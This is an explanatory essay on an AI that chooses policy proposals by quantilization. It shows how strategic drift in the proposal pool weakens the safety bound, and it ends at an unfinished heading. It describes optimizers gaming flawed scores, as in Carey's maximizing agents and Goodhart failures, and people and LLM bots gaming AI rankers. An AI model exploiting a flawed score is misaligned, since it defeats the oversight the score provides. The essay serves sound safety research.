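# Detecting whether policy proposals are drifting toward what an AI selector rewards

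## An AI that chooses among human proposals, and why the pool must stay representative

Strategic drift is a change in a body of policy proposals caused by what the proposers believe an AI rewards. It is a problem for one suggested safeguard on an AI with great influence over public policy, in which people write the policies and the AI may only choose among them. The AI must also choose mildly, by picking at random from the better proposals instead of taking the one it rates highest.

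Suppose a government invites proposals for cutting road deaths and receives 1,000, which form the proposal pool. An AI, called the selector, scores each proposal by how good it predicts the results will be, keeps the best 100 and picks one of those by lottery. Any safety this arrangement offers comes largely from the pool, because a lottery is only as harmless as the proposals in it. If people find out what the selector scores highly and write for it, the same lottery will draw from a different and possibly worse set of policies.

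Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole scheme, including the checks for drift. But the mathematics of mild choice already shows fairly exactly how much protection a given amount of drift can remove.

### Why hold the selector back

The case against always choosing the top-scoring proposal starts from the fact that the selector's score is probably an imperfect measure of how good a policy is. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes how optimization magnifies small gaps between a stated goal and the real one. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

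Goodhart's law covers four kinds of failure. In the regressional form, the score is only partly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a decent team, but a less skilled one than their heights would predict. In the extremal form, strong optimization pushes the choice into a region where the score and the goal are no longer correlated. For example, a score built on ordinary traffic measures might rate a ban on all private travel after dark very highly, because the model behind it counts deaths and leaves out most of what people would lose. Demski and Garrabrant point out that weak optimization may give no warning of this, because it never reaches that region. In the causal form, the score is correlated with the goal but raising it does not bring the goal about, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. In the adversarial form, other agents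 manipulate the score on purpose.

Mild choice remedies the extremal form of Goodhart's law, but strategic drift is mostly adversarial. A lottery does not by itself stop people from writing proposals to score well.

### Quantilizers and the cost guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined "choose mildly" in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), a paper for AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. Taylor's mild optimizer, called a quantilizer, draws candidate policies from a probability distribution called the base distribution. It picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, ranked by score. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer. Taylor's example of a base distribution was a set of actions weighted by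 how likely a human is to take them. In the menu arrangement, the pool of human proposals is the base distribution, and each submission counts once.

We can derive the guarantee in a few lines. P(a) is policy a's share of the pool, Q(a) is the probability that the selector chooses it, and c(a) is its hidden cost, meaning harm that the score doesn't count. We assume for now that hidden costs are never negative.

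1. A policy below the cut has Q(a) = 0. A policy above it has Q(a) = P(a)/q, because the selector spreads the whole probability over a fraction q of the pool. (A policy that straddles the cut gets something in between.)
2. So Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every policy.
3. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all policies. The expected hidden cost of the selector's choice is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of a random draw from the pool.

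MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the factor as 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01.

In the road example, suppose three of the 1,000 proposals each hide a disaster that does 100 units of harm, and the rest hide nothing. A random draw from the whole pool has an expected hidden harm of 0.3. For a random draw from the top 100, the worst case is that all three are in that group. The chance of drawing one is then 3 in 100, and the expected harm is 3, exactly ten times as much. A maximizer doesn't have this tenfold limit. If one of the three scores highest, the maximizer is certain to pick it, and the harm is 100.

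The argument works even if nobody knows which three proposals are bad or what is wrong with them. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. Taylor also proved that if all one knows about the hidden harm is that its average under the base distribution is tolerable, no other way of choosing gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer with the same worst-case guarantee.

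The choice of q remains awkward because a smaller q raises the expected score but loosens the guarantee. Demski and Garrabrant warn that results may seem to improve as the selection tightens, until they suddenly fail. They also ask where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. In the menu arrangement it comes from people, so it matters who those people are and what they know.

### What the guarantee assumes

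The assumption that hidden costs are never negative is a strong one, because policies can also turn out better than their scores. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes the case where the hidden part of a policy's value can be positive or negative.

If hidden gains are at most g and the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most k, a weaker guarantee still holds. The selector's expected hidden loss is at most k/q + g(1 − q)/q, which is 10k + 9g for q = 0.1. The second term arises because hidden gains in some proposals can offset hidden losses in others, so a low average may conceal large losses. With k = 1 and g = 5, the limit is 55, compared with 10 when there are no hidden gains.

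If hidden losses and gains are both unbounded, the guarantee disappears. Suppose half the pool hides a loss of a million units and the other half hides a gain of a million. The average is zero, so the pool looks fine, but a selector with q = 0.5 whose score happens to favour the losing half will draw only from that half. The average stays at zero however large the two equal amounts are, so it puts no limit on the selector's loss. Carey's proof uses the same construction, and it applies to every strategy except drawing at random from the whole base distribution. In the remaining case, where losses are bounded and gains are not, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than anything in between.

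Large public policy reforms are probably closer to the two-sided case, because a change to the banking system or to foreign policy can do great good or great damage through effects that nobody scored. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. The guarantee seems more believable for a menu of limited policies, such as road schemes or local pilot programmes, where someone could justify an upper limit on the hidden gains.

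Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Each task had a flawed score. The hopping robot's score, for instance, rewarded leaning forward, while the real aim was to travel without falling. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of human play. In all three tasks, agents that maximized the flawed score reached high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. The strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

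Some of that gap may come from the learning step. Carey's quantilizers had to approximate the top-scoring play with a neural network, whereas a selector with a menu draws an actual proposal. Still, these are small experiments on games, so applying their results to policy is an extrapolation.

The whole scheme also depends on the premise that proposals from people who are blind, meaning unaware that the selector will choose, are tolerable on average. Carey calls the corresponding condition k-adequate demonstration. The idea is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will still show them in behaviour. For example, people who propose traffic policy rarely suggest abolishing travel, though nobody told them not to. No theorem supports this assumption for policy proposals, and it could be false. Most proposals never become law, so we have little experience of what would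 happen if a government enacted them at random. A very rare kind of proposal that does enormous harm could also dominate the average without ever appearing in a sample.

### What drift does to the bound

The reference distribution, R, is the mix of proposals people would write if they knew nothing about the AI selector. The pool may closely resemble R at the start, but it moves away from R as proposers learn about the selector.

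The density ratio measures how far. For any kind of proposal, it is the number of times more common that kind is in the pool than in the reference distribution. Suppose it is never more than r. Then P(a) ≤ r × R(a), and since Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q, the two steps combine:

Q(a) ≤ (r/q) × R(a)

If costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost of the selector's choice is now at most r/q times that of a blind proposal. With q = 0.1 and r = 4, this limit rises from 10 times to 40 times. In the road example, the three disastrous proposals per thousand become twelve. If all twelve reach the top 100, the chance of drawing one is 12 in 100 and the expected cost is 12, which is 40 times the original 0.3. Carey's version, which allows for hidden gains, also loosens, and for k = 1 and g = 5 its limit rises from 55 to 235.

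Taylor's inequality still holds whatever the pool contains, so the expected harm from the selector's choice is at most ten times the pool's average. But no one has reason to trust the pool any longer, and because its average harm is unknown, the bound guarantees little.

There is no bound when the pool contains kinds of proposal that the reference distribution lacks, because the density ratio is then infinite. Carey proved the corresponding result for strategies in general. If a strategy ever takes an action that the demonstrations never include, its worst-case performance can be arbitrarily bad, because good average behaviour in the demonstrations gives no information about that action. A single new kind of proposal is enough to remove the bound if it scores well enough to reach the top fraction.

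The factor r/q is a ceiling, and actual harm may be far below it. Proposers might respond to the selector by costing their plans more carefully, which would be both drift and an improvement. Kinds of proposal that never score high enough to be selected can become more common without adding to the harm from the choice. The ceiling matters because nobody can observe the harm directly, so nobody can tell from the scores whether drift is harmful.

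An average measure of drift is a poor substitute for r, as work on language models shows. Developers often train a model to score well on a learned measure of human approval while penalizing its KL divergence from the original model, which is roughly the average logarithm of the density ratio. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not vanishingly rare, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score despite this penalty and be no more useful than the original. The approval measures they examined seemed to have light tails, but they note that heavy tails are common elsewhere.

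The same arithmetic applies to a proposal pool. Suppose one kind of proposal rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, while the others keep their relative proportions. Then r is 10,000, even though the KL divergence is only about 0.08, far less than the 2.3 that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 introduces on its own.

r is harder to use than the formula suggests, partly because it depends on which proposals count as the same "kind". Almost no text in the pool appears word for word in the reference distribution, so any usable comparison has to group proposals by measured features such as length, cost or time horizon. The bound then holds only if the proposals within each group are no worse on average in the pool than in the reference distribution. If people start attaching thirty-year plans to bad policies because the selector rewards long horizons, that condition can fail while the measured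 r is still modest.

The other complication is that a government's selector will choose repeatedly, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If harms add up over the rounds, the total expected harm is still at most r/q times what it would be under the reference distribution. If the harm comes from a combination of policies chosen in different rounds, the factors multiply. With q = 0.1, a damaging pair of choices in two rounds can be 100 times as likely as under random draws from the pool. If r = 4 in both rounds as well, the pair can be 1,600 times as likely as under draws from the reference distribution.

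### Telling strategic drift from background drift

Proposals also change for reasons unrelated to any AI. After a recession, for example, people propose more job schemes. Background drift is the change that would have happened without the selector, and strategic drift is the change caused by proposers' beliefs about the selector. Both can happen at the same time, and they may look alike to someone who examines only the pool.

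Machine learning research makes a similar distinction. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) separates "performative drift", which a deployed predictive model causes, from "intrinsic drift", which has other causes, and allows for both in the same data stream. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) likewise separates endogenous from exogenous shifts, with an ageing population as an example of an exogenous shift. Strategic drift differs in that it depends on what proposers believe about the selector. They may be wrong about what it rewards, and they may start to adapt before anyone has switched it on.

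Only strategic drift is a reason to distrust the pool, but comparing the pool with an old reference sample would also pick up other changes over time. A government that wants to keep the guarantee therefore has to gather a reference sample at about the same time as the pool, from people who do not know that the selector will choose. It must compare the sample with the pool feature by feature in each round, to estimate how far the density ratio has moved and whether new kinds of proposal have appeared. It must then correct the selector's draw by giving less weight to the kinds that have become too common.

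## How proposals change once people know an AI will choose

How far the pool of proposals shifts depends on what proposers gain by changing their proposals and what they give up to do so. Machine learning researchers study this trade-off under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which picks a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and a Contestant, who knows something about the rule and can alter a case by giving something up. The same model fits a policy menu if the AI selector plays the Jury.

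A proposer starts with an idea x and submits the version x′ that makes

score(x′) − cost(x, x′)

as large as possible. The cost covers the work of turning x into x′ and whatever the proposer loses by asking for something other than what they wanted. The version that comes out best is the proposer's best response.

Proposals drift most in the features that the selector rewards and that people can change with little loss to themselves. Suppose the selector gives a road plan two points for every year of its time horizon, and stretching the plan by d years is as bad for its author as losing d²/10 points. The net gain, 2d − d²/10, is largest at d = 10, so the author turns a ten-year plan into a twenty-year plan, gaining 20 points and losing the equivalent of 10. If the loss from stretching were ten times as large, the author would add only one year.

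A quantilizer gives every proposal in the top fraction the same chance of being chosen, so points above the cut-off add nothing. In the road example, reaching the top 100 gives a proposal a 1% chance of adoption. An author who would work 1,200 hours to be certain of adoption would therefore work about 12 hours for a place in the top 100. If each extra point takes two hours, that author will raise the score by at most six points. With the cut-off at 70, someone whose plan scores 66 will raise it to exactly 70, while people whose plans score 60 or 80 will leave them unchanged. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) derives the same pattern for fixed cut-offs in general, where only people within reach of the cut-off raise their scores, and they stop once they reach it.

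A cluster of scores just above the cut would then be a sign of drift. But the cut in a menu isn't fixed. If 80 authors raise their scores to 70, there are 180 proposals for 100 places, and anyone who expects this will aim higher. The lottery gives each author a weaker incentive than a maximizer, which would be certain to adopt the top-scoring proposal, but it gives many more authors a reason to try.

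A scoring rule that ignores gaming can end up little better than guessing. In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), the accuracy of a classifier that ignored gaming fell from 81% to about 54% once people could respond to it. Guessing would have given 50%.

### Six ways the pool can shift

The model describes one person revising one proposal, but a pool can also change because different proposals enter it.

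| Route | Example | Trace in the submitted texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The author of a speed-camera plan keeps the plan and rewrites it in the selector's vocabulary | Wording changes while measures and costs stay the same |
| Changed substance | A resident who wanted speed bumps at one junction asks for a thirty-year rebuild | Costs, time horizons or measures change |
| Imitation of past winners | A roundabout scheme wins, and the next round is full of roundabouts | Texts grow more similar to earlier winners |
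| Near-copies | A toll company submits its scheme in 50 versions | Clusters of almost identical texts, unless the company paraphrases well |
| Different people taking part | Consultancies start to submit and residents' groups stop | The mix changes, but the texts don't show why |
| Good ideas withheld | A cycling group keeps back a plan for lower speed limits because only building works have won | None, because the text doesn't exist |

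Near-copies quickly distort the selection because each one counts as a separate submission. If the toll company's 50 versions all score above the cutoff, the pool grows to 1,049 and its top tenth to about 105. The company then has a 48% chance of winning, compared with 1% for a single entry.

Withheld ideas are the hardest to notice. Someone who reads only the pool can't tell a plan that nobody thought of from a plan that nobody bothered to send. Withholding shows up only when a kind of proposal is rarer in the pool than in a reference sample. It also raises the density ratio for everything else. If half of what people would have proposed never arrives and the rest is unchanged, the remaining kinds make up twice as large a share of the pool on average.

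A change in who submits proposals can look the same as a change in what the same people propose. If a pool contains more thirty-year plans, the same people may be planning further ahead, or engineering firms may have replaced residents. Telling which happened requires records of who submitted each proposal.

### Gaming and improvement

Suppose the selector favours road plans that include a maintenance budget, and the share of plans with one doubles in a year. The roads will be better if drawing up the budget makes people find money for upkeep, but if they paste in a standard table, the plans will score higher without making the roads any better.

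Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference in terms of cause and effect. In their example, a software company screens applicants partly by how much they have contributed to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule has produced improvement. If good engineers merely tend to contribute, the extra contributions leave skill where it was and the applicants are gaming the rule. Formally, with Y as the quality that the company really cares about,

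improvement = average Y after people respond − average Y before.

A rule encourages improvement if this average is above zero, and gaming otherwise. A rule can therefore count as encouraging improvement even if many individuals game it.

Miller and colleagues show that it can be a mistake to reward only features that make a policy better and to treat a response to any other feature as gaming. Letters of support from ambulance crews, for instance, don't save lives, but good plans tend to attract them. Rewarding letters improves the plans if the easiest way to get them is to study the crash sites and fix the plan, but not if it's easier to ask a friend at the ambulance station. The effect of rewarding a feature therefore depends on what people find easiest to change as well as on what causes what.

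A drift detector compares texts, and in the maintenance example the texts could be the same in both cases. The detector would report that budgets had become twice as common, but it couldn't distinguish the two cases. More proposals wouldn't help, because the detector lacks information about results. Miller and colleagues prove a related result about designing rules. Under fairly mild assumptions, any method that could always find a rule that encourages improvement, where one exists, could also determine which of two linked variables causes the other. Observational data generally can't settle that. For policies, the missing information would have to come from pilots, expert review or the record of enacted schemes, and a selector that picks one policy per round produces very little of it.

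Miller and colleagues note that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement from the point of view of whoever runs the system. A tenants' association that learns to phrase its demands so the selector scores them properly may reasonably argue that it is only getting a fair hearing.

### What authors do to climb a ranking

The best evidence on imitation comes from research on search engines, where authors rewrite pages to rank higher. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest among 52 students on an information retrieval course. For each of 31 search queries, such as "used car parts", five or six students wrote texts of up to 150 words, and a program ranked them. The contest had eight rounds, and students earned exam credit for high places. From the second round on, they could see how the program had ranked everyone's previous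 texts, but the organizers never told them how the program worked.

Raifer and colleagues found that losers copied the winners. In texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, measured features, such as the share of query words they contained, moved towards the values in earlier winners, whether they had started above or below those values. The paper also proves that copying the winner is a reasonable strategy for writers who assume only that the ranking has a single peak, meaning that texts score worse the further they are from some ideal. The last winner is the best clue to where the peak lies, so losing writers limit their possible regret by moving their texts towards it, and the winning writer has no reason to move.

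Imitation of this kind is fairly easy to measure. In rounds where the winner changed, a classifier could label texts as the next winner or a loser with 87.8% accuracy, using only changes in the texts and no information about how the program ranked them. Labeling every text a loser would have been 75.3% accurate. So publishing the winning policies might be enough to make other proposals more like them, even if the selector's scoring stays secret, and the shift should be detectable in the texts.

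The texts also got worse in some ways. As the rounds went on, human judges found fewer of them relevant to the query. Keyword stuffing, the unnatural repetition of search terms, declined until the organizers raised the rewards in the fifth round, then increased. This is consistent with higher stakes bringing more manipulation, but there was no comparison group with unchanged rewards. The organizers had also begun to reward students for departing from their starting sample text, and some did so by adding irrelevant material, so competition alone may not explain the whole decline in relevance.

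Later contests included language models. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), Bardas, Mordo and colleagues entered bots in a contest on 15 queries without telling the students. The bots received past rankings and instructions to rank higher while staying close to the original text. They gained more places than the students. Judges also found 80% of the bots' texts relevant, against about 65% of the students' texts, so by this measure at least, writing for the ranking program produced better texts.

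The bots sometimes strayed further from the original text than students did. On a scale where an unchanged text scores 1, the bots scored about 0.6 and the students 0.73 in tests on data from an earlier contest. In the live contest, however, the bots stayed slightly closer to their originals than the students did. *RLRF* (2025), which trained language models on feedback from a ranking program, also found that the models were less faithful to the original text than human authors, with or without the training. This matters for a policy menu because its safety depends on the ideas being the ones people actually had.

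Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced all the students with language models. After seven rounds, groups of four models averaged 3.75 or 3.6 distinct texts, depending on the prompt, close to the 3.8 in a comparable human contest. But in a 30-round contest among groups of five, one small model copied so much that only about half the texts remained distinct. Telling another model not to copy kept more variety but lowered the texts' relevance and quality. The choice of model affected the contests more than the choice of ranking program did. All the players in a contest ran on the same small model, which probably made their texts more alike than a mix of models would have. Still, a proposal pool could narrow simply because many people use the same writing assistant, and some of that narrowing would be background drift.

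If the selector is a language model, rewording a proposal may improve its chances of being chosen even if the policy stays the same. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites findings that language models used as rankers favour text written by language models. It adds that researchers who suspect that a language model is helping to review their papers have a reason to write for the model.

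These results may not fully apply to policy. The students had no stake in what their texts said, so they had little reason not to change it, whereas a campaigner for cycle lanes who proposes a bypass gives up much of what they want. I expect committed proposers to imitate less than the students did, and consultancies paid to win to imitate at least as much.

### Paying people to fool a phone app

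The ranking contests had no comparison group of authors who didn't know what they were competing for. A field experiment in Kenya comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge, because it randomized who saw the scoring formula. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to decide who gets a loan.

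In the first stage, after some weeks without incentives, the app paid people to change a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Later the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the owner a certain way based on phone use, for example as a high earner. Some participants saw the formula it used, and others learned only what it was predicting.

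When people could see a standard formula, its payment errors were 23% larger than when they couldn't. A formula that allowed in advance for the expected gaming had errors only 9.3% larger than those of the hidden standard formula, even when people could see it. Changes such as sending fewer texts were gaming in Miller's sense, because they don't make anyone richer.

Among people who saw the formula, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% among people who didn't. Most of these estimates are noisy, and even among people who saw the formula, only 16.7% were both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant.

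The people who didn't see the formula still knew that an algorithm was judging them, what it was predicting and how much money was at stake, so they weren't blind enough to serve as a reference sample. In this group, 21.1% of the estimated changes went significantly against the formula, possibly because people acted on wrong guesses about it. If proposers behave the same way, announcing a selector while hiding its criteria could still shift the pool in directions that don't raise the score, which a detector that tracked only scores would miss.

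The experiment also suggests which features drift first. People could change their outgoing texts and calls more easily than incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. Simple totals and averages were easier to change than measures of how much behaviour varied from day to day. In policy proposals, wording will probably change before costings, and costings that an author can invent will probably change before endorsements that someone else has to give. Paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask for a call back, though 94.5% of such side effects that Björkegren and colleagues estimated were not statistically significant.

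The stakes were only a few dollars a week, and phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income and intelligence even before anyone had a reason to game it. The effect could be quite different in size for a policy worth millions to its proposer. Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, as proposers surely would.

### Changing behaviour to teach the AI

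All of this assumes that people want to win, but they may also change what they do to influence the AI. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, published in 2024, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. The sums ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers told some participants that an AI would learn the game from their decisions.

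Those participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. The best-response model in which money is the only reward can't explain this, because the AI paid them nothing for being fair. The researchers didn't ask participants why they did this, so the motive is uncertain. Kool suggests that people may not have been thinking about the AI's future, and that the situation may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

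Something similar could happen in a proposal pool. Someone who believes that the selector learns from submissions might send in a generous plan for compensating crash victims to show the selector what people value, even with little hope of winning. That would be strategic drift only if the person also believed that the selector rewards such plans, but it would weaken the guarantee either way.

Participants also kept playing more fairly after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained the AI. If proposers behave the same way, a government can't get an unaffected sample of proposals by telling people that the selector is switched off.

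## Collecting proposals from people who do not know about the selector

A government's measurement of drift in the pool is only as good as its reference sample, because a flaw in the sample can look like drift or hide real drift.

Some authors don't know that the selector exists. Others know that it exists but not what it scores highly, or not that it can get a policy adopted. Authors in a reference sample should not know that the selector exists. Experiments on job and college applications show why hiding only what it scores highly isn't enough.

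### How people present themselves to an AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. The researchers told some participants that an AI would assess them and others that a person would, without revealing what either assessor valued. Participants who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a person. The researchers call this shift the AI assessment effect.

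In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Those facing an AI rated their approach to tasks as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a 7-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those facing a person did. They also believed the AI cared more about analytical qualities than a person would (5.79 against 4.19). Four replications with a combined 1,424 people found effects of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. Study 2, with 1,166 Americans recruited to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, found an effect of 0.30. The effect was stronger among younger people but didn't depend significantly on how much people knew about AI or how they felt about it.

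Imaginary applications have no consequences, so two other studies used real ones. In the pilot study, the researchers advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. Among 278 applicants, those applying to the AI rated themselves 4.41 on average, and those applying to the human rated themselves 4.02. The difference was barely significant, and the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

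In Study 4, a cleaner test, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, to win a place in a real research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to a score between 10, if they take the top four places, and 26, if they take the bottom four. A ranking that favoured neither kind would score 18. The median was 16 for people facing an algorithm and 18 for people facing a person.

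Studies 5a and 5b used the same ranking task but changed what people believed about the algorithm. In Study 5a, with 2,321 people, one group had to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. Their median was 20, the same as for people facing a human assessor, compared with 18 for people who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In Study 5b, with 2,370 people, the researchers told one group that it was a mistake to think an algorithm couldn't process emotions and intuition, and asked them for a reason it might be able to. This reversed the effect, with a median of 21 for this group, compared with 20 for a human assessor and 19 for an algorithm without the exercise.

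The writing exercises also caused uneven dropout. In Study 5a, 196 people left the group that had to question its expectations, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, and Study 5b had a similar imbalance. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more obliging, so the sizes of these effects are less certain than the sample sizes suggest.

Still, the two studies suggest that people were responding to their own idea of the AI. If policy authors do the same, a news story claiming that the selector rewards compassionate policies could change what they propose even if the scoring stays the same. People who know about a selector but not what it rewards will write for the selector they imagine, so they are as unsuitable for a reference sample as the Nairobi phone users who never saw the scoring formula.

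People may also suspect an AI selector when nobody has mentioned AI. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken game-based tests from Equalture, an employment software company that hadn't mentioned whether a human or an algorithm made the assessment. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), the applicants' average guess was 4.69. Those who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was 0.12, so suspicion accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in reported adjustment.

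All these results concern self-descriptions, not policy proposals. Changing a self-rating from 5 to 6 takes no work, but rewriting a road plan takes time and may mean giving up part of what its author wanted. Someone writing for an AI might plausibly add a cost table and cut the account of a bereaved family, but no experiment has shown this.

### Separating the AI from the competition

People also change what they write when they know other people will judge it. Study 3 included a group that expected no assessment, which separates this effect from the effect of the AI. The researchers asked 1,485 participants to describe how they approach tasks, and randomly assigned them to expect assessment by an AI, by a human or by nobody. At least four days later, 1,138 of them returned and repeated the exercise, randomly assigned this time to an AI or a human.

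Among people who completed both stages, the average analytical self-rating in the first stage was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. The total shift splits into two parts:

(AI − none) = (human − none) + (AI − human)

0.43 = 0.18 + 0.25

So 0.18 points of the shift come from being assessed at all, and 0.25 points come from the assessor being an AI. This split is rough, since the published confidence intervals, converted back to the 7-point scale, are about 0.04 to 0.33 for the first part and 0.12 to 0.37 for the second.

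If these were features of policy proposals, only the 0.25 would count as strategic drift. A government that compared its pool with ideas from volunteers who expected no competition would measure 0.43 and overstate the AI's effect by about 70%.

Small shifts in an average can matter when there is a cut-off. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an organization accepted only people who rated themselves above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them may have passed the cut-off only because their answers varied between occasions. A quantilizer also has a cut-off, so a modest shift in the pool could change which proposals enter the lottery.

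In exploratory measures from Study 3, people facing an AI rated their own creativity, risk-taking, effort and attention to ethical and social considerations lower than people facing a human did. If policy authors responded to an AI selector in the same way, their proposals might neglect some of the harms that the selector's score is most likely to miss.

Proposals written for human judges are also shaped by selection, because authors learn what officials like, and consultancies have written for officials for decades. Such proposals are the right comparison if a government trusts what it gets under ordinary human selection and wants to know what the AI has changed. If the government suspects that competition itself makes proposals worse, it also needs a sample from authors who expect no selection.

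### Choosing a design

A government can use old proposals, ask for new ones for some other genuine reason, or run an experiment that varies who will choose.

| Design | What authors are blind to | What else differs from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Archive from before the selector was announced | The selector's existence, tastes and stakes | Date, and often the question, the population and the writing tools; stakes and effort reflect the older competition |
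| New proposals for another true purpose | The selector's existence, tastes and stakes | Population and question, unless the organizers match them; stakes and effort are usually lower |
| Random assignment to "people will choose" | The selector's existence, if they don't suspect it | Compared with the AI group, only the expected chooser and any change in effort that this causes |
| Random assignment to "no selection" | The selector's existence, if they don't suspect it | Compared with the AI group, also the competition and the stakes, so probably effort |
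| Random assignment to "an AI will choose" | At most the selector's tastes | This group stands in for the pool and can't serve as a reference sample |

An archive has the great advantage that its contributors had never heard of the selector, so they could not have written for it. It can also contain proposals from people with a lot to win, such as engineering firms that spent weeks on a bid. But if the road-safety archive dates from five years ago, any difference from today's pool could come from the selector or from changes in vehicles, prices and laws since then. An archive of only winning proposals is an even worse comparison, because today's pool also includes losing ones.

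The second design keeps the date the same. A road-safety charity could collect ideas for a handbook and really publish it, and the government could then compare those ideas with the pool. But contributors will probably write less than people competing for a multimillion-pound scheme, and their plans may lack costings. A large prize would help, but authors would then write for its judges.

Random assignment deals with most of these differences. Suppose a government divides eligible road-safety proposers into three groups by lottery. It tells the first group that an AI will choose one of their schemes, the second that a panel of people will, and the third that researchers will study their ideas but nobody will choose among them. All three statements can be true if the government sets aside money for one scheme from each of the first two groups. The lottery makes the groups alike on average,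 apart from chance and any difference in who drops out. If people work less hard on a plan for an AI, that is part of the effect and needs no correction.

The experiment still measures only how these people respond to a new selector. It can't show what happens after five rounds, when losers have copied winners and consultancies have learned the scoring. It is useful as an early estimate of an AI selector's effect, which a government can compare with the difference between its real pool of proposals and an archive.

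### The archive design in UK research funding

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, is preparing something close to an archive study. In September 2026 it announced plans to explore AI-assisted assessment of grant applications, starting with a retrospective trial that will compare an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made (UKRI, 2026).

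Those applicants had good reason to expect human readers. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* forbids assessors to use generative AI except to polish the language of their reviews. The trial's stated aim is to compare decisions, but UKRI could also use the AI's scores, if it kept them, to see how that AI rates applications written for people. It could later run the same AI on applications from people who knew about it and see how much the scores had changed.

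*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) has already tested six language models on such an archive, made up of 2,267 recent applications to two of UKRI's research councils. The best model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the mean reviewer score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its average correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, a little below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. It did much worse against the funding panels, where its correlation with individual members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between one member and another.

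Yusuf suggests that such scores might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. The archive can't show whether the correlations would hold in that use, because its applicants weren't writing for a language model. If applicants knew that a model could reject them, they would have a reason to write for it, and the scores might then track quality less well. An archive is therefore a good baseline for drift, but it may overstate how well an AI will perform once applicants know about it.

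Access to losing applications also matters. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that UKRI is opening up data on up to 2,000 proposals for research on AI in peer review. According to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, one project in this area has access to both funded and unfunded applications and will test AI in several roles, including screening out low-quality proposals.

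Background drift in such an archive could be large. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* describes rises in applications that began soon after ChatGPT launched, ranging from 14% for one British Academy fellowship scheme to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The researchers behind the figures think that AI writing tools played a significant part. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points out that tighter finances have also increased competition for grants. Comparing a 2021 archive with a 2027 pool would mix the effects of these changes with those of anything applicants did to please an AI assessor.

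### What CRANE applicants knew

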